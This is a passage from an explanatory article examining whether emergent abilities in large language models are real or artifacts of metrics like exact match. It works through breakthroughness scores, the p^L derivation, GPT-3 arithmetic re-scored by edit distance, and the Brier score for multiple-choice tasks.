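They offer the scores 5, 10, 20 and 90 as an example that still suggests a discontinuous jump, but its breakthroughness is 8.5, well below the threshold of 20. A threshold of 8 would catch it, but would also flag steady progress in a larger model family. Thirteen equally spaced scores, one for each LaMDA size, have a breakthroughness of 12.

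No single threshold can work for every family, because a straight line's score depends on the number of models. Dividing breakthroughness by the number of steps would give every straight line a score of 1 and the example a score of 2.8, but the score would still depend heavily on tiny differences between small models.

Xia and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models from Meta, at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and used the breakthroughness and linearity formulas to choose tasks. They found that the formulas were not sufficient to identify which tasks improved steadily and which broke through, so they also inspected the curves by eye, a kind of judgement the automatic score was supposed to avoid. They ended up with 12 tasks that improved steadily and six that broke through.

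### Sharp curves and predictable ones

Xia and colleagues also tested the models at many points during training, which fills in some of the gaps between model sizes. They used the same multiple-choice accuracy metric throughout. On the six breakthrough tasks, the finished models' accuracy rose suddenly with size, but accuracy grew more gradually during training, which they describe as smooth and continuous growth.

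This result suggests that widely spaced models can make progress look more abrupt than it is, even without a change in the scoring rule. But accuracy on individual tasks fluctuated a lot between checkpoints, which makes it hard to judge how smooth the underlying trend was. Average accuracy on the six tasks also rose steeply once perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) fell below 8, so progress can be continuous and still be concentrated in a fairly narrow range.

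A high breakthroughness score also doesn't mean the jump was unpredictable. Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict BIG-Bench scores from the model family, model size, task and number of examples in the prompt. The network explained more than 95% of the variation in scores on randomly selected records it had not seen. It did almost as well on the tasks that Wei and colleagues called emergent (94%) as on the rest (95%).

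Modified arithmetic, which has high breakthroughness, was among the tasks the network predicted best. Ye and colleagues think this is because the network had seen the jump on the same task in other model families or with other numbers of examples. Predicting a jump under those conditions is much easier than predicting one that no model has yet shown, and they expect prediction from a task's description alone to remain difficult.

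### Chance among many comparisons

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the list of emergent abilities on the grounds that, with enough curves to look at, some will jump by chance. They estimate that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, or around a million combinations of task, metric and model family. With so many, they argue, the probability that at least one shows an emergent ability by chance might be high.

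The multiplication is wrong, because 220 × 40 × 10 is 88,000. Even that is too high for the hand-annotated list, which uses only each task's preferred metric, leaving about 2,200 possible combinations of task and family. The triplets are also not independent, since different metrics often score the same outputs.

The argument doesn't need a million triplets, however. If one combination in a hundred jumped by luck, 2,200 combinations would still produce about 22 false cases. The probability of a chance jump on a given task matters more, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't estimate it.

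Whether luck could explain a result depends mostly on the size of the test. A modest rise on a 32-item test could easily be luck, but GPT-3 could not plausibly score 80% on 2,000 three-digit additions by luck.

Zhao and colleagues found that breakthroughness can also vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Testing on more questions would not remove this variation, because the seed affects what the model learns.

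Chance could therefore reasonably explain modest rises on short tests, particularly when only the largest model in one family shows them. It is a poor explanation for modified arithmetic, where both GPT-3 and LaMDA went from near zero to clearly above it. For chance to explain all 67 emergent tasks, about a third of the 210 tasks would have to produce a false jump.

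## Why exact match on multi-token answers makes gradual gains look sudden

Counting which metrics go with jumps can only show an association, but Schaeffer and colleagues also propose a mechanism. Their short chain of formulas starts with a loss that falls smoothly as models grow and ends with a score that seems to jump from zero.

### From loss to score

The first step assumes that the cross-entropy loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

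loss(N) = (N / c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form to the loss on text in general. Schaeffer and colleagues use this form only as an illustration, and their argument would also work with any other smoothly falling loss.

Since the loss is a negative logarithm, undoing the logarithm gives p, the probability of the correct token:

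p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

An answer of L tokens passes exact match only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss(N))

Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of wrong tokens, and roughly the edit distance, is

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

For a five-token answer, the formulas give these values.

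| Loss per token | p | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 2.5 |
| 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.168 | 1.5 |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.859 | 0.15 |

For a five-token answer, when per-token accuracy p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the model gets one more token right on average and exact match gains 3 percentage points. When p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the model again gets one more token right on average, but exact match gains 42 points. The slope of p^L, where L is the number of tokens in the answer, is L × p^(L−1), so one extra percentage point of p adds about 0.04 points of exact match at p = 0.3 and 3.3 points at p = 0.9.

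The distortion grows with answer length. At a per-token accuracy of p = 0.9, a model gets 90% of one-token answers exactly right, 59% of five-token answers and 12% of twenty-token answers. Edit distance grows only in proportion to length. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted this contrast and tested it on GPT-3's arithmetic.

Appendix A.2 of Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 preprint defines ε as the probability that a token is wrong, but it gives the expected edit distance as about L(1 − ε) instead of Lε. With five tokens and an error rate of 0.1, the printed formula gives 4.5 wrong tokens instead of 0.5. The version published at NeurIPS repeats the error. This doesn't affect the argument, because the main text uses the probability of a correct token and has the right formula.

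The same appendix treats the number of mismatched positions as a lower bound on edit distance, which is also wrong. The output 7249 differs from the target 9724 in all four positions, but two edits fix it: inserting a 9 at the front and deleting the 9 at the end. The linear formula can therefore overstate the distance when a model drops or shifts a digit.

### What the curve looks like against model size

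Published plots show model size, rather than p, on the horizontal axis. Suppose a model family has α = −0.5 and a loss of 1.2 per token at 1 billion parameters, and the answers are again five tokens long.

| Parameters | p | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1B | 0.02 | 0.00000001 | 4.9 |
| 1B | 0.30 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 10B | 0.68 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| 100B | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 1,000B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.2 |

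A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold increase in model size the same width, so the range from 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, where exact match is practically zero, takes up a quarter of the plot. On a linear axis it would take up less than a thousandth, and the curve would appear to rise quickly and then level off. A logarithmic axis makes sense for models whose sizes differ by factors of ten, but it creates the long flat stretch that makes the later rise look like a threshold.

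Under this model, a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis of model size, without making the rise any steeper. In the example, the five-token curve is the one-token curve shifted by a factor of 25 in size, so a 100-billion-parameter model does as well on five tokens as a 4-billion-parameter model does on one. The one-token curve would look just as abrupt if the family included models small enough to show its flat beginning.

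The steepness depends on α alone. For exact match to climb from 10% to 90%, N has to grow by a factor of about 22 if α is −1 and about 480 if α is −0.5. With −0.076, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for text in general, the factor is more than 10¹⁷, which is too gradual to look sudden. So the model reproduces the published jumps only if the loss on the task falls much faster than the loss on ordinary text. That may well be true of arithmetic, but showing it requires measuring the loss on the task, because the smooth scaling of the overall loss doesn't establish it.

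Testing few large models makes the gain look even more abrupt. If the imaginary developer had skipped the 10-billion-parameter model, exact match would go from 0.2% to 55% in a single step, and edit distance would also drop sharply, from 3.5 to 0.6. The two metrics differ mainly among the small models, where edit distance is already improving but exact match stays near zero. Gaps between large models exaggerate a rise under any metric, but they don't cause the flat stretch before it.

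### Zeros on small test sets

Because test sets are finite, a model with a small chance of answering each item correctly can score exactly zero. At a per-token accuracy of p = 0.3, a model gets a five-token answer right about once in 400 attempts, so it will score zero on a 100-item test about 78% of the time. A model with p = 0.15, which gets half as many tokens right, will score zero about 99% of the time, so the test will usually show no difference between the two.

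Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution. A 100-item test cannot show a difference smaller than one in a hundred, and exact match pushes small models' scores far below that. At p = 0.3, a researcher would need about 1,230 items with five-token answers, or about half a million with ten-token answers, to have a 95% chance of seeing one success. Edit distance makes better use of the same data because 100 five-token answers contain 500 tokens. If token errors are independent, the 100-item test would put the mean edit distance at 3.5, give or take 0.1.

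A row of zeros on a short test is therefore weak evidence that small models lack an ability. The obvious remedy is a longer test, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra sums for GPT-3. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) get finer-grained scores without adding questions. They randomly sample the model's answers to the same question until it has been right a set number of times (one or two in practice) or reaches a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts.

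Hu and colleagues trained their own models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and could measure success rates of around one in 100,000. These rates rose steadily with model size. One of their tasks was the BIG-Bench test of naming a film from emoji, which is on the list of emergent abilities. They removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could guess those by luck. Their largest model succeeded in about 0.26% of attempts, so a single pass through 100 questions would most likely produce no correct answers.

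The method is limited because it measures random sampling, whereas most of the published scores at issue came from one answer per question. It also works only when guesses are almost never correct. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses can hide a small model's real progress.

### Where the assumptions fail

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent and that the assumption of a constant error rate is "empirically false". How much this matters depends on what p stands for.

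If p comes from the loss, the product is well justified. The loss on each token takes the earlier correct tokens as given, so multiplying those probabilities gives exactly the chance that a model sampling at random will write that sequence of tokens. The chance of a correct answer can be slightly higher because, as Hu and colleagues note, GPT-4's tokenizer can build "123" in three different ways. The edit-distance formula is then less reliable than the product, because a model that has written a wrong digit continues from its own mistake, and the later digits may be more or less likely to be right.

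If p is instead the share of correct tokens in the model's written answers, correlation between errors can greatly change exact match. Suppose half of all tokens are correct and each answer has five tokens. If errors are independent, 3% of answers are fully correct. If errors always occur together, so that each answer is either all right or all wrong, 50% are. The average edit distance is 2.5 in both cases. With strong enough clustering, exact match would rise linearly with p and would no longer explain why gradual gains look sudden.

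*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors cluster in a few important tokens, and it cites a measurement in which only 9% of the tokens in natural text counted as key. How well models predicted the other 91% was almost unrelated to their task performance. If only two tokens in a five-token answer are hard, exact match behaves like p², which bends much less than p⁵. Sums are not much like natural text, though, because every digit has to be right.

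Accuracy also varies by position. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), language models spelled out tokens letter by letter. Every model got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, and accuracy then declined but stayed above 70% through the fifth letter. For a given average accuracy, this variation lowers exact match. Five positions with accuracies of 0.95, 0.85, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.45 average 0.7, and with independent errors the whole answer is right 14% of the time, compared with 17% if every position had accuracy 0.7. The difference is small, and the average edit distance is 1.5 in both cases.

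Greedy decoding departs further from the derivation. The formula p = exp(−loss) describes a model that samples tokens from its predicted probabilities, but a greedy model is almost certain to write a digit that has a probability of 0.51. For a greedy model, p has to be the share of questions on which the correct token is the most likely one, and this no longer follows directly from the loss. The derivation also doesn't cover multiple-choice questions, where accuracy depends on a threshold for each question instead of on p raised to the power L.

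### A smooth curve, and a smooth assumption

The curve p^L is continuous, and anyone who knows p and L can predict its value. If this formula is right, exact match scores also change continuously. The change only looks sudden when the test is short, few models are tested, and the token probabilities are unavailable.

The more serious weakness is that the derivation assumes that p improves smoothly, which a reader who doubts that the models improved gradually has no reason to accept. The derivation shows that smooth progress could produce a curve like the published ones, but it can't show that progress was smooth, because a sudden rise in p would also produce a sudden rise in exact match.

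As an example, we can solve the formula for p using each of GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. The table assumes four tokens per answer, which is a high estimate because GPT-3 often put several digits into one token.

| Parameters | Exact match | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.15% | 0.20 |
| 6.7B | 0.90% | 0.31 |
| 13B | 8.40% | 0.54 |
| 175B | 80.4% | 0.95 |

A 54-fold increase in model size raises the implied p by 0.11, and the next doubling raises it by 0.23. Taking the fourth root makes the jump smaller, but the curve still bends clearly. No single power law fits these numbers, because the implied loss falls with an exponent of about −0.08 up to 6.7 billion parameters and about −0.95 after that, regardless of the assumed number of tokens.

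These numbers show that we can't assume compounding over tokens accounts for the whole jump, but they don't prove that GPT-3 suddenly learned to add. The smallest model's 0.15% is about what it might get by writing numbers of roughly the right size. A few easy sums, such as those with round numbers, could also raise the small models' scores while they made no progress, or a lot of progress, on the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly recommends splitting scores by difficulty, because a mixture of easy and hard questions can create a threshold that neither group has alone. Token-level scores are needed to measure how much compounding contributes, and the GPT-3 re-scoring supplied some.

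If success follows exp(−cN^−a), with c and a positive, then plotting log(−log(success)) against log N gives a straight line. Hu and colleagues find that the line stays straight when each token has its own starting difficulty, because the constants add up. They also prove that if the steps of a task improve at different rates, progress on the whole task slows down on this plot as models grow, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits it. A task whose progress *speeds up* on this plot needs some explanation other than many steps compounding.

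Hu and colleagues found that progress accelerated with model size on five of BIG-Bench's eight "unnatural in-context learning" tasks, in which the model has to pick up a deliberately odd pattern from a few examples. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge. The researchers suggest that a model may contain several competing mechanisms for a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. They fitted a curve based on this idea to the data, but admit that they tested the idea only superficially. The evidence for acceleration is suggestive at best, because each task had only 20 questions and no model had more than 2.4 billion parameters.

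Schaeffer and colleagues discuss two other ways the underlying ability might really change abruptly. The power law could have a break, so that the loss begins to fall faster at some model size. Or a model could learn many small, separate skills, and a task that needs several of them would become possible only once the model had learned every skill the task requires. They call the second idea "a very interesting hypothesis" that deserves more study.

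### The vision experiments

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether a metric alone can create jumps by applying deliberately harsh metrics to small image models whose performance improved smoothly with size. One metric was the share of images that a network could reconstruct with an error below a fixed cut-off. Another counted a set of handwritten characters only if the network classified all of them correctly. With suitable cut-offs and set sizes, these metrics produced curves that resembled the published emergent abilities.

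These experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to produce a sudden jump in real networks as well as in algebra, but they don't show that such a metric caused the jumps in language models. The experimental results were to be expected, because a strict enough cut-off will turn almost any steady improvement into a late, steep rise.

### How the claim changed

In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", a much stronger conclusion than the derivation could support. In the NeurIPS version, they wrote that it was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities".

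The published version softened other passages too. The caption of the preprint's main diagram said that metrics, not fundamental changes in the models, create emergent abilities. The published caption says that the choice of metric *can* explain the observations and that they don't *require* such changes. The published version also adds that both explanations could be true, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to. A new limitations section notes that several of the models with claimed emergent abilities, including PaLM and Gopher, were private, so nobody outside could re-score them.

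The preprint already allowed that language models might have emergent abilities, and the published paper kept the sentence saying that three factors (the metric, too little test data and too few large models) can "fully" explain sharp and unpredictable changes, so the revision wasn't a complete reversal. Still, the evidence supports the revised wording, "possibly responsible for some", but not the earlier "likely wholly responsible". Schaeffer and colleagues' paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS and kept its title throughout, which may be why people often cite it for the stronger claim.

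### When only the whole answer counts

Some critics accept the algebra but think it misses what matters. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports Wei's view that the earlier findings of emergence were sound, because in arithmetic the right answer is all that matters. Hu and colleagues similarly object that a smooth substitute metric does not explain why exact match, the metric they care about, rises so suddenly.

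Their complaint is only partly fair. The derivation explains the rise in exact match, at least in outline, as the Lth power of a steadily improving quantity, but the rise is still real for a person who needs correct sums. It is an open question whether people's own judgements of usefulness have this kind of threshold, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they know of no study that has measured it.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, makes the objection in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares the models to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, while the probability of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Measuring the height instead of the success rate makes the sudden change disappear, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with their metrics.

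Barak nonetheless concludes that not all emergence is a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require every step in a series to succeed, and one mistake can make the later steps wrong. He illustrates this with k coins. As the probability that each coin lands heads rises, the probability that they all do rises much more sharply. This is the same p^L curve, but here the task itself, rather than a researcher's choice, requires every part to be right.

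The curve also shows how long a task a model can complete at a given accuracy per step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works this out for a success rate of 50%. If accuracy is constant and steps are independent, a model that gets 90% of steps right can complete about 7 steps, one that gets 99% right can complete 69, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the task the model can complete ten times as long. Real models do not follow the formula exactly, because their accuracy changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

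None of this shows that the models themselves changed suddenly, just as an athlete who clears a hurdle for the first time has not learned a new kind of jumping. Barak's argument is strongest on whether anyone could have predicted the success. Predicting when the athlete will clear the hurdle is easy for someone who knows to measure the height of the jumps, and in four-digit sums the digits are an obvious thing to measure. For many harder tasks, though, nobody knows what the component steps are until a model or a person has solved the task. Barak writes on Windows on Theory that even a developer who can precisely predict a planned model's loss may be unable to tell which new tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation could not.

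## GPT-3 arithmetic re-scored with token edit distance

The formulas predict how a model's scores should change when the same outputs are scored by a different rule. Schaeffer and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-3's arithmetic, one of the best-known cases of claimed emergence. They chose GPT-3 because the public could query it, which let them collect its answers and score each one in several ways.

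### The experiment

In March 2023, OpenAI offered four sizes of the model: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues call them the InstructGPT/GPT-3 family. InstructGPT is GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. They give the sizes but not the exact versions they queried.

The models did two tasks, multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two solved examples, compared with the 50 that Brown and colleagues used in 2020. The researchers collected answers with both greedy decoding (temperature 0) and random sampling from the models' output probabilities (temperature 1).

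They then scored the same outputs by exact match, which they call accuracy, and by token edit distance. Because both curves are based on the same outputs, any difference in their shapes must come from the scoring. Differences in training between the four models could affect the shape of either curve, but they couldn't explain why the same answers show sudden improvement under one metric and gradual improvement under the other.

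### Three predictions and their results

The first prediction was that the jump would disappear under token edit distance. For answers of four or five digits, exact match rose sharply with model size, as in the published claims. Schaeffer and colleagues report that edit distance on the same outputs improved "smoothly, continuously and predictably".

The second prediction was that a larger test would show small models scoring above chance even on exact match. The researchers generated more problems and found that all four models scored above chance on both tasks. This fits the 2020 results, in which the smallest GPT-3 model got 3 of 2,000 three-digit sums right.

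Chance accuracy is very low here, though. For two random 4-digit numbers, the best fixed guess at the sum is right once in 9,000 tries. A model that always gets the first digit of a four-digit sum right and guesses the other three would be right once in 1,000. Scores above chance therefore show that small models' answers are related to the correct sums, but not that the models can add.

The third prediction concerned answer length. Exact match should fall geometrically as answers get longer, and edit distance should grow roughly in a straight line. Both should follow from performance on answers of length 1. If a model got 80% of those right, the formulas would give these values:

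| Answer length | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 33% | 1.0 |

Schaeffer and colleagues found both patterns, approximately. They judged the match by eye and did not report a fit.

Later work gives this prediction mixed support. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on adding numbers of up to 100 digits. A common error, which the paper calls a close carry, was to carry a 1 from a column that adds up to 9 or fail to carry from one that adds up to 10. These errors looked largely independent, so a sum with n such columns avoids them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of an error in each. In a random sum, about one column in five adds up to 9 or 10, so accuracy would still fall geometrically with length on average, but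 with fewer chances to fail than there are digits.

GPT-3.5 behaved very differently in *Tokenization counts*. When two numbers of seven to nine digits had a sum longer than either number, the model got only 8.25% of the answers right. In almost all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong, and sometimes later digits were too. If the fourth were the only wrong digit in an eight-digit answer, about 89% of all digits would be right. If errors occurred at that same rate but independently, 38% of the answers would be fully correct.

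### What the target lengths mean

The plots have separate curves for "target string lengths" of 1 to 5, a term that Schaeffer and colleagues do not define further. Windows on Theory describes it as the length of the output, but that does not explain the shorter targets. The sum of two 4-digit numbers is between 2,000 and 19,998, so it always has four or five digits. The product of two 2-digit numbers is between 100 and 9,801, so it has three or four.

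One possibility is that "4-digit" means *up to* four digits, so that 3 + 4 counts as a problem. Sums would then have one to five digits and products one to four, which are the ranges shown on the edit-distance plots. Another possibility is that the researchers scored only the first one, two or three digits of longer answers, which would give the same ranges. (The exact-match plot for multiplication also lists length 5, which no such product can have. It may simply share a legend with the plot for addition.)

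If both numbers were drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 9,999, a one-digit sum would turn up about once in 1.8 million problems. So the researchers must have produced the short sums either by choosing small numbers on purpose or by truncating longer answers.

How answer length is defined matters most for the third prediction. If short answers come from small numbers, longer answers also come from harder sums, so accuracy might fall because of the difficulty rather than because more digits have to be right. Scoring the beginnings of the same answers would avoid that problem, although some digit positions may still be harder than others. The definition matters less for the first prediction, which compares two scores for the same outputs at each length.

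### How many problems the models solved

Schaeffer and colleagues don't say how many problems were in the original test or how many they added, so readers can't work out the resolution of their plots.

This makes low scores hard to interpret. If a small model gets 2% of 100 sums right, its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. With 2,000 sums, the range would be about 1.4% to 2.7%. A small rise between two neighbouring models could therefore be noise with 100 sums but clear progress with 2,000.

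Edit distance makes better use of a small test, so its curves are probably more reliable than the exact-match curves from the same outputs. The improvement depends on the sample size and on how strongly errors cluster within an answer.

### Digits and tokens

The derivation treats an L-digit answer as L tokens, but GPT-3 did not use one token per digit. OpenAI built its vocabulary with byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a body of text. This split numbers inconsistently. *Tokenization counts* shows that nearly all three-digit multiples of 10 got their own token, but many other three-digit strings did not, and that GPT-3 split different four-digit numbers in different places. Some earlier researchers put spaces or commas between digits to force one token per digit. Schaeffer and colleagues do not mention doing so.

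GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens unevenly, so a score in tokens could differ between sums even if the model got the same digits wrong. The researchers seem to have counted digits, since the plotted lengths are 4 and 5 and the text refers to targets with "4 or 5 digits".

Counting digits is a sensible way to grade the answers, but it fits the derivation less closely. The model's loss and probabilities are defined for tokens, so accuracy on a two-token answer should follow p², where p is the probability of getting a token right, rather than p⁴. Using p⁴ with the per-digit probability gives the same result if the model in effect works out each digit separately, because a two-digit token is then correct only when both of its digits are.

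*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) provides some evidence that models do work this way. It found that Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models process numbers digit by digit internally, even though they have multi-digit tokens such as "147". These models are newer than GPT-3 and add almost perfectly, so the finding may not carry over to a small GPT-3 model that can't add.

Counting digits also lets researchers compare models that split numbers differently. In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models from the open Pythia family on arithmetic, with numbers split into groups of one, two or three digits. They scored answers by edit distance in digits, divided by the length of the longer number. On multiplication, exact match was too low to be informative, but the edit score still separated the models. This independently supports the claim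 that exact match can hide real differences, though these models were trained specifically on arithmetic and the study mainly varied the amount of data.

### One extra digit

Edit distance and per-token accuracy both give partial credit, but they can give the same answer very different scores. In the earlier example, 4237 + 5487 = 9724, each digit counts as a token.

| Output | Edit distance | Digits right, by position | Error in value |
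|---|---|---|---|
| 19724 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 10,000 |
| 2724 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 7,000 |
| 9714 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 10 |
| 9699 | 3 | 1 of 4 | 25 |
| 10001 | 5 | 0 of 4 | 277 |

The extra 1 in 19724 puts every digit in the wrong place, as the missing first digit did in 724, but a single edit corrects it.

This mistake is plausible. The thousands column in this sum is 4 + 5 = 9, and a model that wrongly carries a 1 out of it will write 19724. Bie and colleagues would class this as a close carry error, one of the two types that account for most of the mistakes in their study. Edit distance is the better choice here because a single slip counts as only one edit.

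The other common type is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted by one or more places. This is arguably also a single mistake, but it can make every digit wrong. On sums of 40 to 80 digits, Bie and colleagues found that edit distances formed two clusters for most models. Many of the small distances came from carry slips, and many of the large ones came from misalignment. Edit distance therefore doesn't simply count mistakes. If a model family suddenly learned to line up its numbers, the average distance could drop suddenly too.

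### Is edit distance a good measure of arithmetic?

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance measures how similar two strings look, not how well a model can calculate. For example, if the correct answer is 9724, the output 2724 is one edit away but wrong by 7,000. Jason Wei makes a related complaint in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that 37 may be a better answer to 15 + 23 than −2.591, but thinks any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Edit distance does treat some very different errors alike, since 37 and 48 are both one edit from the correct answer, 38.

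The best argument for token edit distance is that language models often get individual digits wrong. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that wrong answers tend to be close to the right ones as strings, but not in value. Most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. On problems with four to eight operands, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit, and often not the last one. GPT-3.5's errors in the fourth digit also fit this pattern, because the wrong digit was usually off by more than one. If a model works on digits separately, the number of wrong digits is a better measure of its progress than the size of the error.

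The numerical error is still relevant. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) finds that models also represent the values of numbers and use them in calculations, though some precision may be lost, so a score based on value would be a useful second check. Zhou and colleagues use one, the absolute value of the logarithm of the output divided by the correct answer. With natural logarithms, it gives 1.27 for 2724 and 0.001 for 9714, which edit distance treats as equal. Schaeffer and colleagues did not try such a score on GPT-3's outputs. If it also improved gradually, the objection would be much weaker.

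A more serious problem is that edit distance can improve without any progress in addition. Eight random digits are on average about six edits away from a four-digit target, while four random digits are only about 3.5 away. A model that learns only how long its answers should be would therefore seem to get much better at addition. The vertical axes of the GPT-3 plots extend to six edits, although no target has more than five digits, which suggests that some models wrote answers that were too long. Learning the right length is some progress, but it isn't what people mean by learning to add. Comparing only outputs of the correct length would show how much of the improvement was due to length.

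### Irregular curves and the logarithmic axis

Berti and colleagues also dispute that the edit-distance curves are smooth. They find irregularities for multiplication at lengths 1, 3 and 4, and for addition at lengths 4 and 5. If the multiplied numbers really have two digits and the added numbers four, these include every length a complete answer can have, so the objection applies to the curves that matter most.

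In defence of the original claim, an uneven curve is different from a sudden jump. The claim requires only that edit distance improve among the small models while exact match stays near zero, and noise from a short test could account for some bumps. But "smoothly, continuously and predictably" is too strong for curves that bend noticeably. Berti and colleagues are also right that no error bounds or statistical test support the claimed match with the mathematical model. Schaeffer and colleagues call the match qualitative, which is fair, but they don't say how bad a fit would have counted against them.

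The last objection, from Berti and colleagues, concerns the larger test. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted its results with accuracy on a logarithmic axis and wrote in the caption that the claimed abilities "evaporate upon using better statistics". On that axis, the distance from 10% to 100% is the same as from 0.1% to 1%. Berti and colleagues point out that for lengths 3 to 5, accuracy still rises from below 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest, and ask whether that is a significant jump.

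The larger test can show that the small models' scores are above zero, which weakens the claim that the ability was absent in them. A logarithmic axis is the right choice for showing this, since a linear one would press all the small values against the bottom. The steep rise in exact match is still there. More test data couldn't have removed it, and only the change of metric offers an explanation for it. Under the formula, raising exact match from 10% to 100% on a five-digit answer requires the accuracy per digit to rise from 63% to 100%, which is a large but much less dramatic improvement.

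### What four model sizes can show

The four models give only three steps in size, and these are unequal. The second model is 3.7 times as large as the first, the third is 5.2 times as large as the second, and the fourth is 26 times as large as the third, so the last step takes up just over half the plot on a logarithmic axis. If edit distance fell by exactly 1 for every tenfold increase in size, it would fall by 0.57, 0.71 and 1.42 over the three steps. Steady progress would therefore seem to speed up at the end when measured from one model to the next.

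The experiment can't show how edit distance changes between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The plot would look the same whether edit distance fell steadily across that range or dropped all at once at 50 billion. The original jump was also in this range. In the 2020 results, the 13-billion-parameter model was the first to do clearly better on three-digit sums, but the API did not offer that size.

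The largest model may also have differed from the others in more than size. In 2020, GPT-3 175B solved about a quarter of four-digit sums, even with 50 examples in the prompt. If Berti and colleagues read the plot correctly, the 2023 version solved nearly all of them with two examples. The most likely reason is further training. If the smaller models benefited less from it, some of the gain at the largest size would be due to training rather than scale.

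The three smaller models are the more useful evidence. If their edit distance improves while their exact-match scores stay close to zero, exact match doesn't capture a change in the outputs, whatever happens at larger sizes. Four models are enough to show this, provided the test is long enough and the change isn't only in answer length.

The edit distance scores are not enough to show that anyone could have predicted the largest model's score. Wei argues that flat scores below some size give no warning of a later rise, even if testing more closely spaced models would show that the rise is smooth. Edit distance might make the rise predictable, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not fit a curve to the three smaller models' scores and use it to predict the fourth. That would have required extrapolating far beyond the data, because the three models span a 19-fold range of sizes and the fourth is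 26 times the size of the largest of them.

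## Multiple-choice tasks re-scored with the Brier score

The formula p^L explains why exact match on long sums can seem to jump, but it doesn't apply to multiple-choice tasks. There the evaluator only compares the options' probabilities, so the model never has to write out a whole answer without a mistake.

Many of the claimed jumps are on multiple-choice questions. In their preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that emergent abilities appear "most commonly" under the multiple-choice grade metric. The scoring explanation needs a second mechanism to cover these cases, and they propose a threshold in each question.

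### A threshold in each question

The grade on a question changes only when the correct option overtakes the strongest wrong one, whereas the Brier score changes whenever the probabilities do. For a test of N questions, the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)²

where pᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it isn't. The score is 0 for a model that is always certain and right, and 2 for one that is always certain and wrong.

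Suppose five models of increasing size answer the same question, and each step in size moves 0.08 of probability to the correct option, A.

| Model | A (correct) | B | C | D | Grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.45 |
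| 5 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.32 |

The Brier score improves at every step, by 0.12 to 0.19. The grade changes once, between the third and fourth models.

The multiple-choice grade and the Brier score can also rank models differently. A model that assigns a probability of 0.48 to the correct option and 0.52 to one wrong option gets a grade of 0 and a Brier score of 0.54. A model that assigns 0.26 to the correct option and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 to the others gets a grade of 1, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.73.

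### From one question to a whole test

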